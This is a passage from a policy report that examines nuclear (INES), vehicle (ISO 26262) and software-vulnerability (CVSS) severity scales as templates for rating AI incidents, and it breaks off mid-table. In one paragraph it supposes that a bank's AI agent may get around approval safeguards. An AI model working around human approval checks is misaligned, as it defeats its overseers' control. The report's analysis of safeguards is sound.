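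Another criterion covers damage to the barriers inside a large nuclear facility. If more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, the event is Level 5, even if no radiation escapes from the building.

### Rating an event that harmed nobody

The remaining criterion is *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards between a hazard and the public. Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody, and a scale based only on actual harm would put them all at Level 0. Cynthia Jones, an adviser at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* that this criterion covers how well the safeguards worked and how close the event came to causing a problem.

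Raters start with the worst accident that could have happened if every safeguard had failed. For a power reactor that could be Level 5 or higher, but a small research reactor holds too little radioactive material to exceed Level 4. Raters then count the independent *safety layers* that were still working, such as a backup pump or an interlocked door. Operating power reactors have a more detailed procedure. The manual uses this table for fuel plants, research reactors and reactors that are shut down:

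| Safety layers left | Worst case Level 5 to 7 | Worst case Level 3 or 4 | Worst case Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

According to the manual, a layer can be expected to fail roughly once in every hundred times it is needed. If layers fail independently, three would all fail together about once in a million times, and two about once in 10,000. Each step up the scale in the first column of ratings therefore means a major accident is about a hundred times more likely, so this criterion measures risk rather than severity. Independence is a strong assumption, so raters may add a level if one cause could disable several layers at once.

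In one of the manual's worked examples, ice blocked the water intake at a power station, and a reactor ran for about an hour without any of its essential on-site electricity supplies. The event harmed nobody and released no radioactive material, but it still got Level 3, partly because the outside grid was likely to fail in such weather, and it did fail soon afterwards.

A rater can't produce such a score without knowing the technology. Two pumps count as two layers only if they don't depend on the same power supply, and checking this requires knowledge of the plant. Even with that knowledge, the manual says, "inevitably judgement must be used".

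The bank could apply the same method to its AI agent. The layers might be approval by a second person, an automatic check of each change, and a quick way to restore the old settings. The bank can count these without testing the agent's abilities, but it may need such a test to estimate the worst case and the reliability of each layer. The worst case depends on what the agent could do with its login if every safeguard failed. Reliability may also depend on the agent, since an approval rule may fail more often if the agent is good at finding ways around it, whereas a backup pump doesn't become less reliable because the fuel is more radioactive.

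INES can also rate a theft before anyone is hurt. In another worked example, somebody stole an industrial radiography device, which uses radiation to look for flaws inside metal. It contained 4 terabecquerels of iridium-192, 50 times the threshold of 0.08 terabecquerels at which that material is dangerous. This put the source in the second most dangerous of five categories and made the theft Level 2. Searchers found the device in a ditch a day later with its shielding intact, and the final rating was Level 1. Gomez and colleagues' trigger for stolen model weights also applies before any injury, but it relies on a judgement about capability, whereas INES can use a physical quantity.

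### The ceiling at Level 7

Only two accidents have reached Level 7, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The manual does not name the accidents in its worked examples, but one of them is plainly Chernobyl. It converts the three main materials as follows:

| Material | Terabecquerels released | Weight | Iodine-131 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 1,800,000 | 1 | 1,800,000 |
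| Caesium-137 | 85,000 | 40 | 3,400,000 |
| Strontium-90 | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 5,400,000 |

For Fukushima, Scientific American's *Is Fukushima really as bad as Chernobyl?* gives an early estimate by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission of 170,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 12,000 of caesium-137. With the same weights, that comes to 650,000, about an eighth of the Chernobyl figure. (The article's own total of 1.8 million terabecquerels appears to be a decimal slip, because the two unweighted amounts add up to 182,000.)

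Chernobyl's release was about 108 times the Level 7 threshold and Fukushima's was about 13 times. If the scale's tenfold steps continued past Level 7, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at 5 million. Fukushima would then be at Level 8 and Chernobyl at Level 9.

The scale's ceiling matters less to someone who lives near the plant. According to the manual, evacuation or sheltering is very likely at both Level 6 and Level 7, so a Level 9 would not change the advice. But many people far away wanted to know whether Fukushima was as bad as Chernobyl, and the shared rating suggested that it was. One critic told The Christian Science Monitor, in *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*, that if the scale was adding to public confusion, "it's making things worse". The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale has the same problem, since a £6 billion event and a £600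 billion one could both be Category 5.

### A magnitude without a ceiling

David Smythe, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, proposed a replacement for the upper levels. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, argues that INES confuses magnitude with intensity and that it is a public relations tool. His scale uses only the release into the air, R, in the same iodine-131 units:

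M = log<sub>10</sub>(20 × R)

The 20 makes a magnitude of 4.0 match the top of INES Level 4, where R is 500. Smythe's own release estimates give these results for the two Level 7 accidents:

- Chernobyl: 20 × 5,200,000 = 104,000,000, so M = 8.0
- Fukushima: 20 × 1,592,000 = 31,840,000, so M = 7.5

A difference of half a unit means Chernobyl released about three times as much as Fukushima. With the Japanese commission's estimate of 650,000, Fukushima would score 7.1. The scale therefore separates the two accidents, has no upper limit, and needs only one number, which anyone can update when a better estimate appears.

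Smythe's scale leaves out most of what INES covers. It can't rate the reactor that lost its backup electricity, because nothing escaped. It also excludes releases into water because, as Smythe explains in *Nuclear accidents*, there is no simple way to quantify their effects on health. The scale measures the release at its source and doesn't predict doses or damage. Measuring the harm would require a separate intensity scale, which Smythe also recommends.

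His formula is also only as objective as the estimates that go into it, so it can't settle a dispute over the size of a release. Smythe ranks the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania second only to Chernobyl, with a release of 3.7 million terabecquerels and a magnitude of 7.9. The IAEA manual describes what is clearly the same accident, and infers from the small doses that the release was orders of magnitude below the value for Level 4. Smythe cites studies of cancer rates near the plant and believes that the US government and courts largely suppressed the evidence.

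The figures for the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union show a similar gap. Smythe's figure is 1 million terabecquerels, which gives a magnitude of 7.3. The manual's matching example comes to about 20,500 terabecquerels, which would give a magnitude of 5.6.

These disagreements affect Smythe's claim that a catastrophic nuclear accident can be expected every 12 to 15 years. He bases it on four such accidents in 60 years, while INES has only two at Level 7. If the manual is right about Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, only two accidents remain catastrophic on Smythe's scale as well, or one every 30 years. An insurer pricing rare AI disasters would have the same difficulty, because with so few events, reclassifying one or two can double or halve the estimated rate.

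### Three ways to reach Level 5

The ceiling affects only the largest accidents, but the mixture of criteria can make a rating hard to interpret at any level. The manual rates three accidents with little in common at Level 5. Its examples don't name them, but the details match Windscale in England, Three Mile Island, and Goiânia in Brazil.

| Accident | What happened | Why it is Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
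| Windscale, 1957 | A reactor fire released the equivalent of 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels of iodine-131 | Size of the release |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, but the containment held and very little escaped | Damage inside the plant |
| Goiânia, 1987 | People took home part of an abandoned radiotherapy machine and broke it open, and four died | Number of deaths |

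Neither Three Mile Island nor Goiânia would have reached Level 4 if rated only on the release of radioactive material. The manual suggests reading "several" deaths as more than three, and on that reading Goiânia would have been Level 4 with one fewer death.

The IAEA had a good reason to include damage inside the plant. Without that criterion, a reactor with a melted core and an intact containment would be only Level 3, the same as a near miss in which no fuel melted. But using the highest result across several criteria hides which criterion set the level. Someone who hears "Level 5" can't tell whether people died, the surrounding land is contaminated, or a company has lost a reactor. MIT FutureTech's rule of using the highest level across types of harm has the same effect.

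### A month to reach the right level

Fukushima also showed that an effect scale works poorly while an accident is ongoing. Japan's regulator first issued lower provisional ratings. It announced Level 7 on 12 April 2011, one month after the earthquake and tsunami, according to *The radiological and psychological consequences of the Fukushima Daiichi accident* (2011).

The delay was largely a lack of data. The earthquake cut off outside electricity, the tsunami flooded the diesel generators, and the batteries ran out within hours, which left the plant's instruments without power. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) reconstructs what raters could have concluded in the first days:

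| Criterion | What they knew | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Nothing about the size of the release | 0 to 7 |
| Barriers inside the plant | Nothing certain about melted fuel | 0 to 5 |
| Defence in depth | The reactors had no cooling | 3 |
| Overall | | 3 to 7 |

On a scale with tenfold steps, a range from 3 to 7 covers a factor of about 10,000. The only firm result came from the criterion that does not measure harm. Engineers could see that cooling had failed, and they knew what happens to a reactor without it. With a new AI system, investigators might learn just as quickly that a safeguard had failed but know much less about what would follow.

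The IAEA now advises countries to publish a range or a minimum, such as "at least Level 3", when they can't support a single number. It warns that frequent changes in either direction damage public confidence. Caution also has a drawback, because "at least Level 3" was true of Fukushima from the start but would have told people very little.

### A scale for communication

The IAEA's main answer to critics is that INES exists to help experts, journalists and the public understand an event after it has happened. Countries should not use it to decide whether to evacuate people, since that depends on the weather, the local population and other things that don't affect the rating. They also should not use it to compare the safety of plants or countries, because serious events are too rare and countries report minor ones differently.

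The IAEA has also seen some operators use INES ratings as performance indicators, which creates pressure to argue for a lower level and wastes time on deciding between Level 0 and Level 1. AI severity levels that trigger fines, reports or insurance payments are likely to create the same pressure, particularly if developers rate their own incidents.

This answer deals well with the complaint that INES was too slow to guide the emergency response, which was never its purpose. It deals less well with the complaint about the scale's ceiling, because the comparison with Chernobyl was a failure of communication. *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* (Dalton, 2012) reports that Denis Flory, then an IAEA deputy director-general, conceded in May 2012 that INES had not played its part as a communication tool during the accident. The IAEA's later guidance suggests answers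 to the public's questions, including an explanation that the Level 7 threshold is well below both accidents, but it does not add a higher level.

### An American test for compensation

US law has a separate test for nuclear accidents that does have legal consequences. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", companies lose certain defences against compensation claims. Victims must still prove their losses and that the accident caused them. To qualify, an accident must meet both parts of the test in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

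The part on radiation requires a substantial release or substantial radiation levels outside the site. A projected whole-body dose of more than 20 rems (200 millisieverts) to a person would meet it, as would contamination above set limits over at least 100 square metres.

The part on harm requires any one of the following outside the site:

- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material
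- one person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million
- at least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million

These harm figures are far below those in the state AI laws, which start at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. Much of the difference comes from the test's purpose, because a test that helps victims claim compensation has to cover accidents well short of a catastrophe. The dollar amounts are fixed, like the state laws' $1 billion, and have not changed since 1968.

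The Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the rule before the NRC existed, deliberately kept the two parts separate. Under the rule, exceeding the radiation limits shows that something exceptional has happened, not that injury is likely. The harm criteria then establish whether the event did substantial damage. The Commission set the limits so low that it thought an accident was extremely unlikely to cause substantial damage without exceeding them.

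The Three Mile Island accident tested that assumption. In April 1980, the NRC determined in *Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station, Unit 2* that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because it did not meet the radiation criterion. The INES manual's figures support that finding, putting the highest possible dose outside the site at 0.8 millisieverts, 1/250 of the whole-body limit. The NRC made no explicit finding on injury and damage.

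Property damage under the rule includes money people lose by taking sensible precautions, such as leaving the area. But an evacuation could cost residents more than $5 million and still not count if little radiation escaped. An AI law structured similarly could exclude the cost of shutting down a payment system as a precaution if the suspected attack turned out to be minor.

The way a test combines its criteria can therefore matter as much as the criteria themselves. INES uses the highest result, so melted fuel was enough to put Three Mile Island at Level 5. The American test requires an accident to meet both criteria, and Three Mile Island did not qualify because radiation was low, regardless of how much harm the neighbours had suffered.

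In July 1979, two campaign groups petitioned the NRC on behalf of neighbours in Middletown, Pennsylvania, asking it to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and to bring its criteria closer to what they believed Congress had intended. The NRC considered changing the rule, but in 2000 its staff recommended in *Rulemaking Issue* that it deny the petition and withdraw the proposed changes. The NRC replied to the petitioners that October.

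## Vehicle safety classes and the loss of the human driver

INES rates events that have already happened, but carmakers have to classify hazards before a car goes on sale. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily somebody could still prevent the injury. Automation did not change the injury rating, but it removed the driver, on whom the prevention rating mostly depended.

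### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation, because a steering fault is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. They then give each combination three ratings.

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
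|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death |
| Exposure | E0: the situation is too unlikely to consider | E4: high probability, such as more than 10 per cent of driving time |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The standard ties severity to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the medical scale behind the road-injury levels in the first section. Under one of its methods, a crash is S3 if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing an injury at level 5 or 6. The same threshold applies to injuries at level 3 or above for S2, and to any injury for S1. These definitions do not depend on the vehicle's technology. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard counts only harm to people, not property damage, so the bank's $40 million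 outage would be S0.

The top class, S3, covers a wide range of harm. By the trucking regulator's fractions, an 11 per cent chance of one level 5 injury equals about 0.065 of a death. A certain death is about 15 times as bad, but both are S3. A coach crash that kills 30 people is also S3.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level*, from A to D, which determines how strict the safety requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

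The integrity level is closer to a measure of risk than of severity. A potentially fatal hazard in a rare situation (S3, E2, C3) gets level B, and so does a hazard that causes light injuries in a common one (S1, E4, C3). The levels also aren't tied to stated accident rates. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 specifies neither how much risk is acceptable nor how much each level must reduce risk. A risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe would have to state how much risk is acceptable.

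### A drift off the road

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane. In one case from this report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car is travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour on a divided highway. The system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid object.

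They rated this event for several degrees of automation. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) gives the ratings for an attentive driver, and the main report gives those for an inattentive one.

| | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
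| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Integrity level | B | D |

The road, the crash and the likely injuries are the same in both columns. The level rises from B to D only because the inattentive driver can't be relied on to steer back in time.

Becker and colleagues included the inattentive driver because of reports that people misuse Level 2 systems. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver may take about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, while others suggest that drivers need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. A car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

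Cars at Levels 4 and 5 don't need a human driver, and some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. Becker and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in ISO 26262 on controllability for such vehicles. They chose C3, the most cautious class, partly because no rule required a backup system that could take over.

Four of the five hazards the researchers studied rose from level B to level D as the human driver was removed. The fifth, in which the system steers too far, was at D throughout. Level D requires the highest class in all three ratings, so they must have judged that in at least one situation even an attentive driver would struggle to correct the car.

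The absence of a driver doesn't automatically lead to a C3 rating, because the standard's definition, reproduced in FAME's *Controllability* (2025), refers to the timely reactions of "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. A pedestrian can also avoid the harm by jumping clear. But in the example, nobody outside the car can stop it from leaving the road.

Controllability is a capability, though a person's rather than the machine's. ISO 26262 can define injury without referring to what anyone can do, but it can't assign an integrity level that way.

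### The driver as a hidden safeguard

The driver's abilities also affect the ratings of parts unrelated to automation. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, explain that engineers can usually accept a lower integrity level for a component if they expect a competent driver to cope when it fails. Their examples include pressing harder on the brake pedal after losing power assistance, holding the car steady after a tyre bursts, and steering to a stop by starlight when the headlights fail.

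Suppose engineers rate a loss of brake assistance S3, E4 and C1, which gives level B. Another company then buys the car and adds a self-driving system that can't press the pedal harder to compensate. The brakes haven't changed, but the same fault would now be rated C3, which calls for level D. Either the new system has to compensate for the fault as the driver would have, or somebody has to redesign the brakes.

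The company may not know that the problem exists. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a developer without access to the original safety analysis might have to guess what its system must handle. They recommend examining how the vehicle's parts can fail, and assuming that defects reported by owners of similar cars, such as unintended acceleration and long delays in braking, could happen again.

The same hazard can also get a different level depending on which part of the car causes it. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves unexpectedly. If the brakes cause the swerve, engineers may assume that the driver can still steer, and so assign a lower level than if the steering causes it.

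### Hazards without a fault

A self-driving car can also cause a crash when every part works as designed. In Hoffmann and Frase's example, a car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun, which can happen even if its camera and computer aren't broken. ISO 26262 doesn't cover a system's normal performance, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses the *safety of the intended functionality*.

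ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by incomplete specifications or the limits of the technology. A *triggering condition*, such as low sun, turns one of these weaknesses into dangerous behaviour. Developers look for such conditions and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk, severity and harm, so it still measures severity by injury to people.

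Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before release. If a car could meet a very large number of hazards, each extremely rare, testing would miss many of them. Their example is a system that might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person because it was trained on too few pictures of people in yellow clothing.

Other standards apply specifically to automated driving. UL 4600 calls for a safety case from developers, as Google's framework does, and covers damage to property and the environment as well as injuries. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) also lists ISO/TR 4804, which gives design and testing guidance for Levels 3 and 4, and ISO 34502, which sets out a scenario-based method for evaluating safety.

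### What engineers dispute

Many engineers accept that a driverless car should normally get C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives C3 as the expected rating from Level 3 upwards, since the person in the car might be blind or have no driving training. But if every driverless car gets C3, the rating no longer distinguishes between them. A car with a second steering system would get the same class as a car without one, even though the second system could prevent a crash if the first failed. Koopman and Widen call using controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic".

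Controllability was difficult to rate even with a human driver. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), safety engineer Helen Monkhouse recalls many lively debates with colleagues about whether a driver could prevent a given accident, and describes the assessments as subjective. Automation makes the judgement harder because the driver may not understand what the system is about to do. Monkhouse therefore argues in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022) for re-examining controllability when a person and a machine share control.

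A test of language models suggests that the ratings are hard to reproduce. In *SAFARI* (2026), the best of 18 model configurations scored 0.261 out of 1 for matching the reference integrity levels, and a simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171. The scores don't measure how often human engineers would agree with each other.

Exposure and severity may need new ratings as well. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure depends on the automated system. For example, a robotaxi that takes quiet streets will meet fewer lorries than one that takes motorways. Koopman, Kane and Black add that different patterns of use could change severity too. Engineers would then have to rate severity again, using the same injury scale.

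Koopman and Widen also object, more broadly, that injury is too narrow a measure of harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some robotaxis had stopped in place to avoid a crash and so blocked emergency vehicles. No incident definitively resulted in an injury, but the delays put people at risk. Eleven of the 74 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and a method that examines one hazard at a time would not show that pattern.

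They propose counting any adverse outcome as a loss, including harm to society, and requiring vehicles to meet a set of constraints besides reducing total risk. In one hypothetical case, road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. If 20 of 100 people killed had been pedestrians, the new figures would be 40 of 50. Measured by total injuries, this would be a large improvement, but many people would not accept it. The broader definition accounts for this objection but makes losses harder to compare, because their definition of risk would replace severity with "importance to stakeholders", which is not based on a medical scale.

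### Adapting the method

Engineers have continued to use ISO 26262 for vehicles without drivers. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) applied it to a vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) used the same procedure for vehicles in a depot. It distinguished speeds below 10 miles per hour from higher speeds, and areas closed to pedestrians from areas open to them. Limiting speed makes injuries less severe, and keeping people out reduces exposure, so a depot can lower its risk without relying on a person to take control of the vehicle.

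Public roads offer fewer such options. Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, defend the method by dividing controllability into two parts that engineers can test. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and a formula combines them:

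C = min(3, T + penalty)

T is the transferability class. The penalty is 0 for the two best predictability classes, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst. If a driverless car can usually pull onto the shoulder in time (T1) and other drivers can easily read its movements (P1), it gets C1. For the drift off the road, which is S3 and E4, C1 would give level B in the standard's table. A car with no workable backup (T3) would get C3 and level D.

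This calculation only illustrates the formula, because Shinde and colleagues don't propose lowering any vehicle's official level. They would report the result as extra evidence alongside the standard rating. They also warn against counting a backup system twice, once to lower the integrity level and again as a safeguard that meets that level's requirements.

The class depends on conditions as well as design. If the shoulder is blocked and the car can only stop in its lane, a system designed for T1 may achieve only T2. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the car drives. Even if a backup system works in all of 300 independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it works at least 99 per cent of the time. Shinde and colleagues also require separate tests if developers have trained the driving software to score well on predictability,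 since it may have learned to score well without becoming easier to anticipate.

The proposal keeps the structure of ISO 26262 by replacing the driver's ability with the vehicle's. Classifying a hazard in advance would still depend on a capability test. But a better backup system would lower the hazard's rating, whereas greater abilities raise a model's tier in the AI companies' frameworks.

### Editions in force

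The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, is still in force, as is the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Becker and colleagues used the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, but the definition of controllability is worded the same in both. Shinde and colleagues use the same classes.

ISO lists the 2018 text as due for revision. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a page from the German standards institute, work began in October 2024 on a new version of the part that contains the hazard classes. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) says the third edition will probably be published in late 2027, though the date could change. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicts updates on artificial intelligence, but that doesn't show how the new edition will treat controllability.

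### Supervision beyond cars

Koopman and Widen suggest that similar problems will arise in many other safety-critical systems. In their view, these systems are all losing the "closely attentive human operator" who can keep a system within its limits. That operator may also have served as a *moral crumple zone*, a person blamed for a failure that the equipment caused. They expect these problems to become more pressing as automation exceeds people's practical ability to oversee it.

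Koopman and Widen don't discuss AI agents by name, but their description suggests that when a person supervises an agent, the equivalent of controllability would be whether that person is paying attention and can still intervene effectively. A clerk who approves the bank agent's changes without reading them is present but isn't paying attention. They offer no classes for rating such a supervisor, and ISO 26262's classes concern people's ability to avoid physical injury, not a payment failure.

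## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

Security engineers also rate dangers before any harm occurs, but their main scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), covers damage to data and computer services rather than injuries. It scores each software flaw from 0 to 10, and companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, a US-based nonprofit, maintains the system, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes scores in the US National Vulnerability Database. A newer system for AI agents starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do and has access to.

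### Heartbleed under version 3.1

Most users work with the *base score*. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* bases it on features of the flaw that don't change over time, and assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments where the software runs. Its metrics describe how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and the impact on confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the service running). None of them measures deaths, financial losses or the number of people affected.

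Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, was in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. These are its ratings under version 3.1:

| Metric | What it describes | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | 0.77 |
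| Privileges required | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else must take part | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches components beyond the flawed one's security boundary | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality | Data disclosed | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Data altered | None | 0 |
| Availability | Service lost | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula for combining the weights:

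- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

If the scope had changed, the formula would use a different impact equation and multiply the sum by 1.08. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores from 9.0 to the maximum of 10 are Critical.

Just over half of Heartbleed's score comes from how easy the flaw is to exploit. Ease of exploitation affects how likely harm is, so CVSS "severity" is not harm severity as the first section defined it. It isn't risk either, because the base score doesn't include whether anyone is trying to exploit the flaw.

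The base score also leaves out most of the exposure. A flaw that let an outsider stop a service without reading any data would score 7.5 too, since a High rating for availability has the same weight of 0.56. The score would be the same whether the flaw was in a bank's payment system or a chess club's website. An optional *environmental score* can distinguish the two by multiplying the 0.56 by 1.5 where availability matters a lot and by 0.5 where it matters little. This raises the bank's score to 9.3 and lowers the chess club's to 5.7.

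Unrelated flaws often share a score even without such differences. An analysis on dotat.at counts 2,592 possible combinations of ratings but only 101 possible scores, and finds that the combinations bunch towards the middle of the scale.

### The same flaw under version 2

Version 2 had a different formula and different ratings, set out by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, in *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*. Heartbleed was again as easy to exploit as the scale allowed, but its confidentiality rating was only Partial, with a weight of 0.275:

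- Impact = 10.41 × 0.275 = 2.863
- Exploitability = 20 × 1.0 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 9.997
- Base score = (0.6 × 2.863 + 0.4 × 9.997 − 1.5) × 1.176 = 4.96, which rounds to 5.0

The flaw went from 5.0, a Medium score, to 7.5, a High one, although nothing about it had changed. Scoring it with the middle and top confidentiality ratings in each version shows where the increase came from:

| | Middle rating | Top rating |
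|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 5.0 (Partial) | 7.8 (Complete) |
| Version 3.1 | 5.3 (Low) | 7.5 (High) |

If the vulnerability had kept its middle rating in version 3.1, the new formula would have raised its score by only 0.3. The other 2.2 points came from a new definition of the top rating. Version 2 reserved that rating for vulnerabilities that disclosed everything on the system. In version 3.1, stealing a small amount of data is enough if the consequences are direct and serious, as with a server's private encryption keys.

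A company that counted its High-rated flaws each year would therefore see a jump when it changed versions, even if its software was no worse. It couldn't simply convert the old figures, because some Partial ratings would become Low and others High, so somebody would have to reassess each flaw. The previous change of version caused a similar difficulty. Scarfone and Mell (2009) compared versions 1 and 2 and found that the newer scores were more varied.

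### Where the weights come from

The best-known critics of CVSS worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, summarise the group's 2018 paper, which argued that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified" and that companies often used the base score directly as a measure of risk. In his slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017), Art Manion, one of the critics, lists himself as a contributor to CVSS and a member of the group that maintains it.

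The group also objected to doing arithmetic with ordinal ratings. None, Low and High only give an order, but the formula converts them to 0, 0.22 and 0.56, and those values can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. Heartbleed, with one High impact, scores 7.5, while an equally exploitable flaw with three Low impacts scores 7.3. If the weight for Low were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the ratings would keep the same order, but the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above Heartbleed.

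Treating severity as risk can lead to poor decisions about what to fix first. A company that works strictly from the highest score downwards will fix a vulnerability scored 9.8 that nobody is exploiting before one scored 7.5 that criminals are exploiting every day. Fixed cut-offs encourage this, such as the score of 4.0 used in a payment-card rule that FIRST's *User Guide* mentions.

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) later added, in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, that CVSS did not account for context or for consequences to human life, for instance when a flaw is in a medical device. The group's alternative is a decision tree, described in detail in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021). An analyst answers questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how it could affect public safety. The answers determine the instruction, such as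 to fix the flaw immediately or defer the fix. This avoids CVSS's arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which answers lead to which instruction.

According to *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, the maintainers set the formula's weights by first rating real vulnerabilities and sorting them into severity groups. They then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results matched those groups. The formula therefore approximates expert judgement. This is a reasonable way to make experts' ratings quick to reproduce, but it doesn't show that vulnerabilities with higher scores do more damage.

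FIRST largely agrees with its critics about risk. It emphasises that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that users should also consider factors such as financial losses and the threat of injury. Many users apply CVSS more broadly than FIRST advises. Of the 196 users Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 56 per cent used CVSS in risk assessments, while only 55 per cent used the optional scores at work.

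### Version 4.0 and human safety

Version 4.0, published in 2023, dropped the simple formula. According to its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the maintainers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, and experts ranked the groups by comparing them. This addresses part of the objection to arithmetic, because the order now comes from direct comparisons. But the scores are still numbers from 0 to 10, so users can still average them.

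The new version also replaced the scope metric with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for other affected systems. In the bank example, the second set could cover the payment system that an attacker reached through the agent.

A supplier can rate a flaw's danger to people as Negligible or Present, but this rating is supplemental and doesn't change the score. An organisation that uses the product can also enter a safety value when it rates the flaw's effects on other systems in its own environment, and this can raise the score. A hospital could do this for a flaw in an infusion pump.

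The safety value partly addresses the complaint about medical devices, but it does not grade injuries by severity. It applies whenever a flaw could cause at least one serious injury, so a flaw that could seriously injure one patient gets the same value as one that could kill 50. The road-injury scale, by contrast, distinguishes six levels of harm to a single person.

### How often scorers disagree

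Severity scores can be compared only if different people would give the same flaw the same score. Wunder and colleagues tested this in the winter of 2020–21 with people who used CVSS version 3.1 and had worked with CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant rated four of eight real flaws using written descriptions, which most participants found clear.

| What participants had to decide | Majority | Minority |
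|---|---|---|
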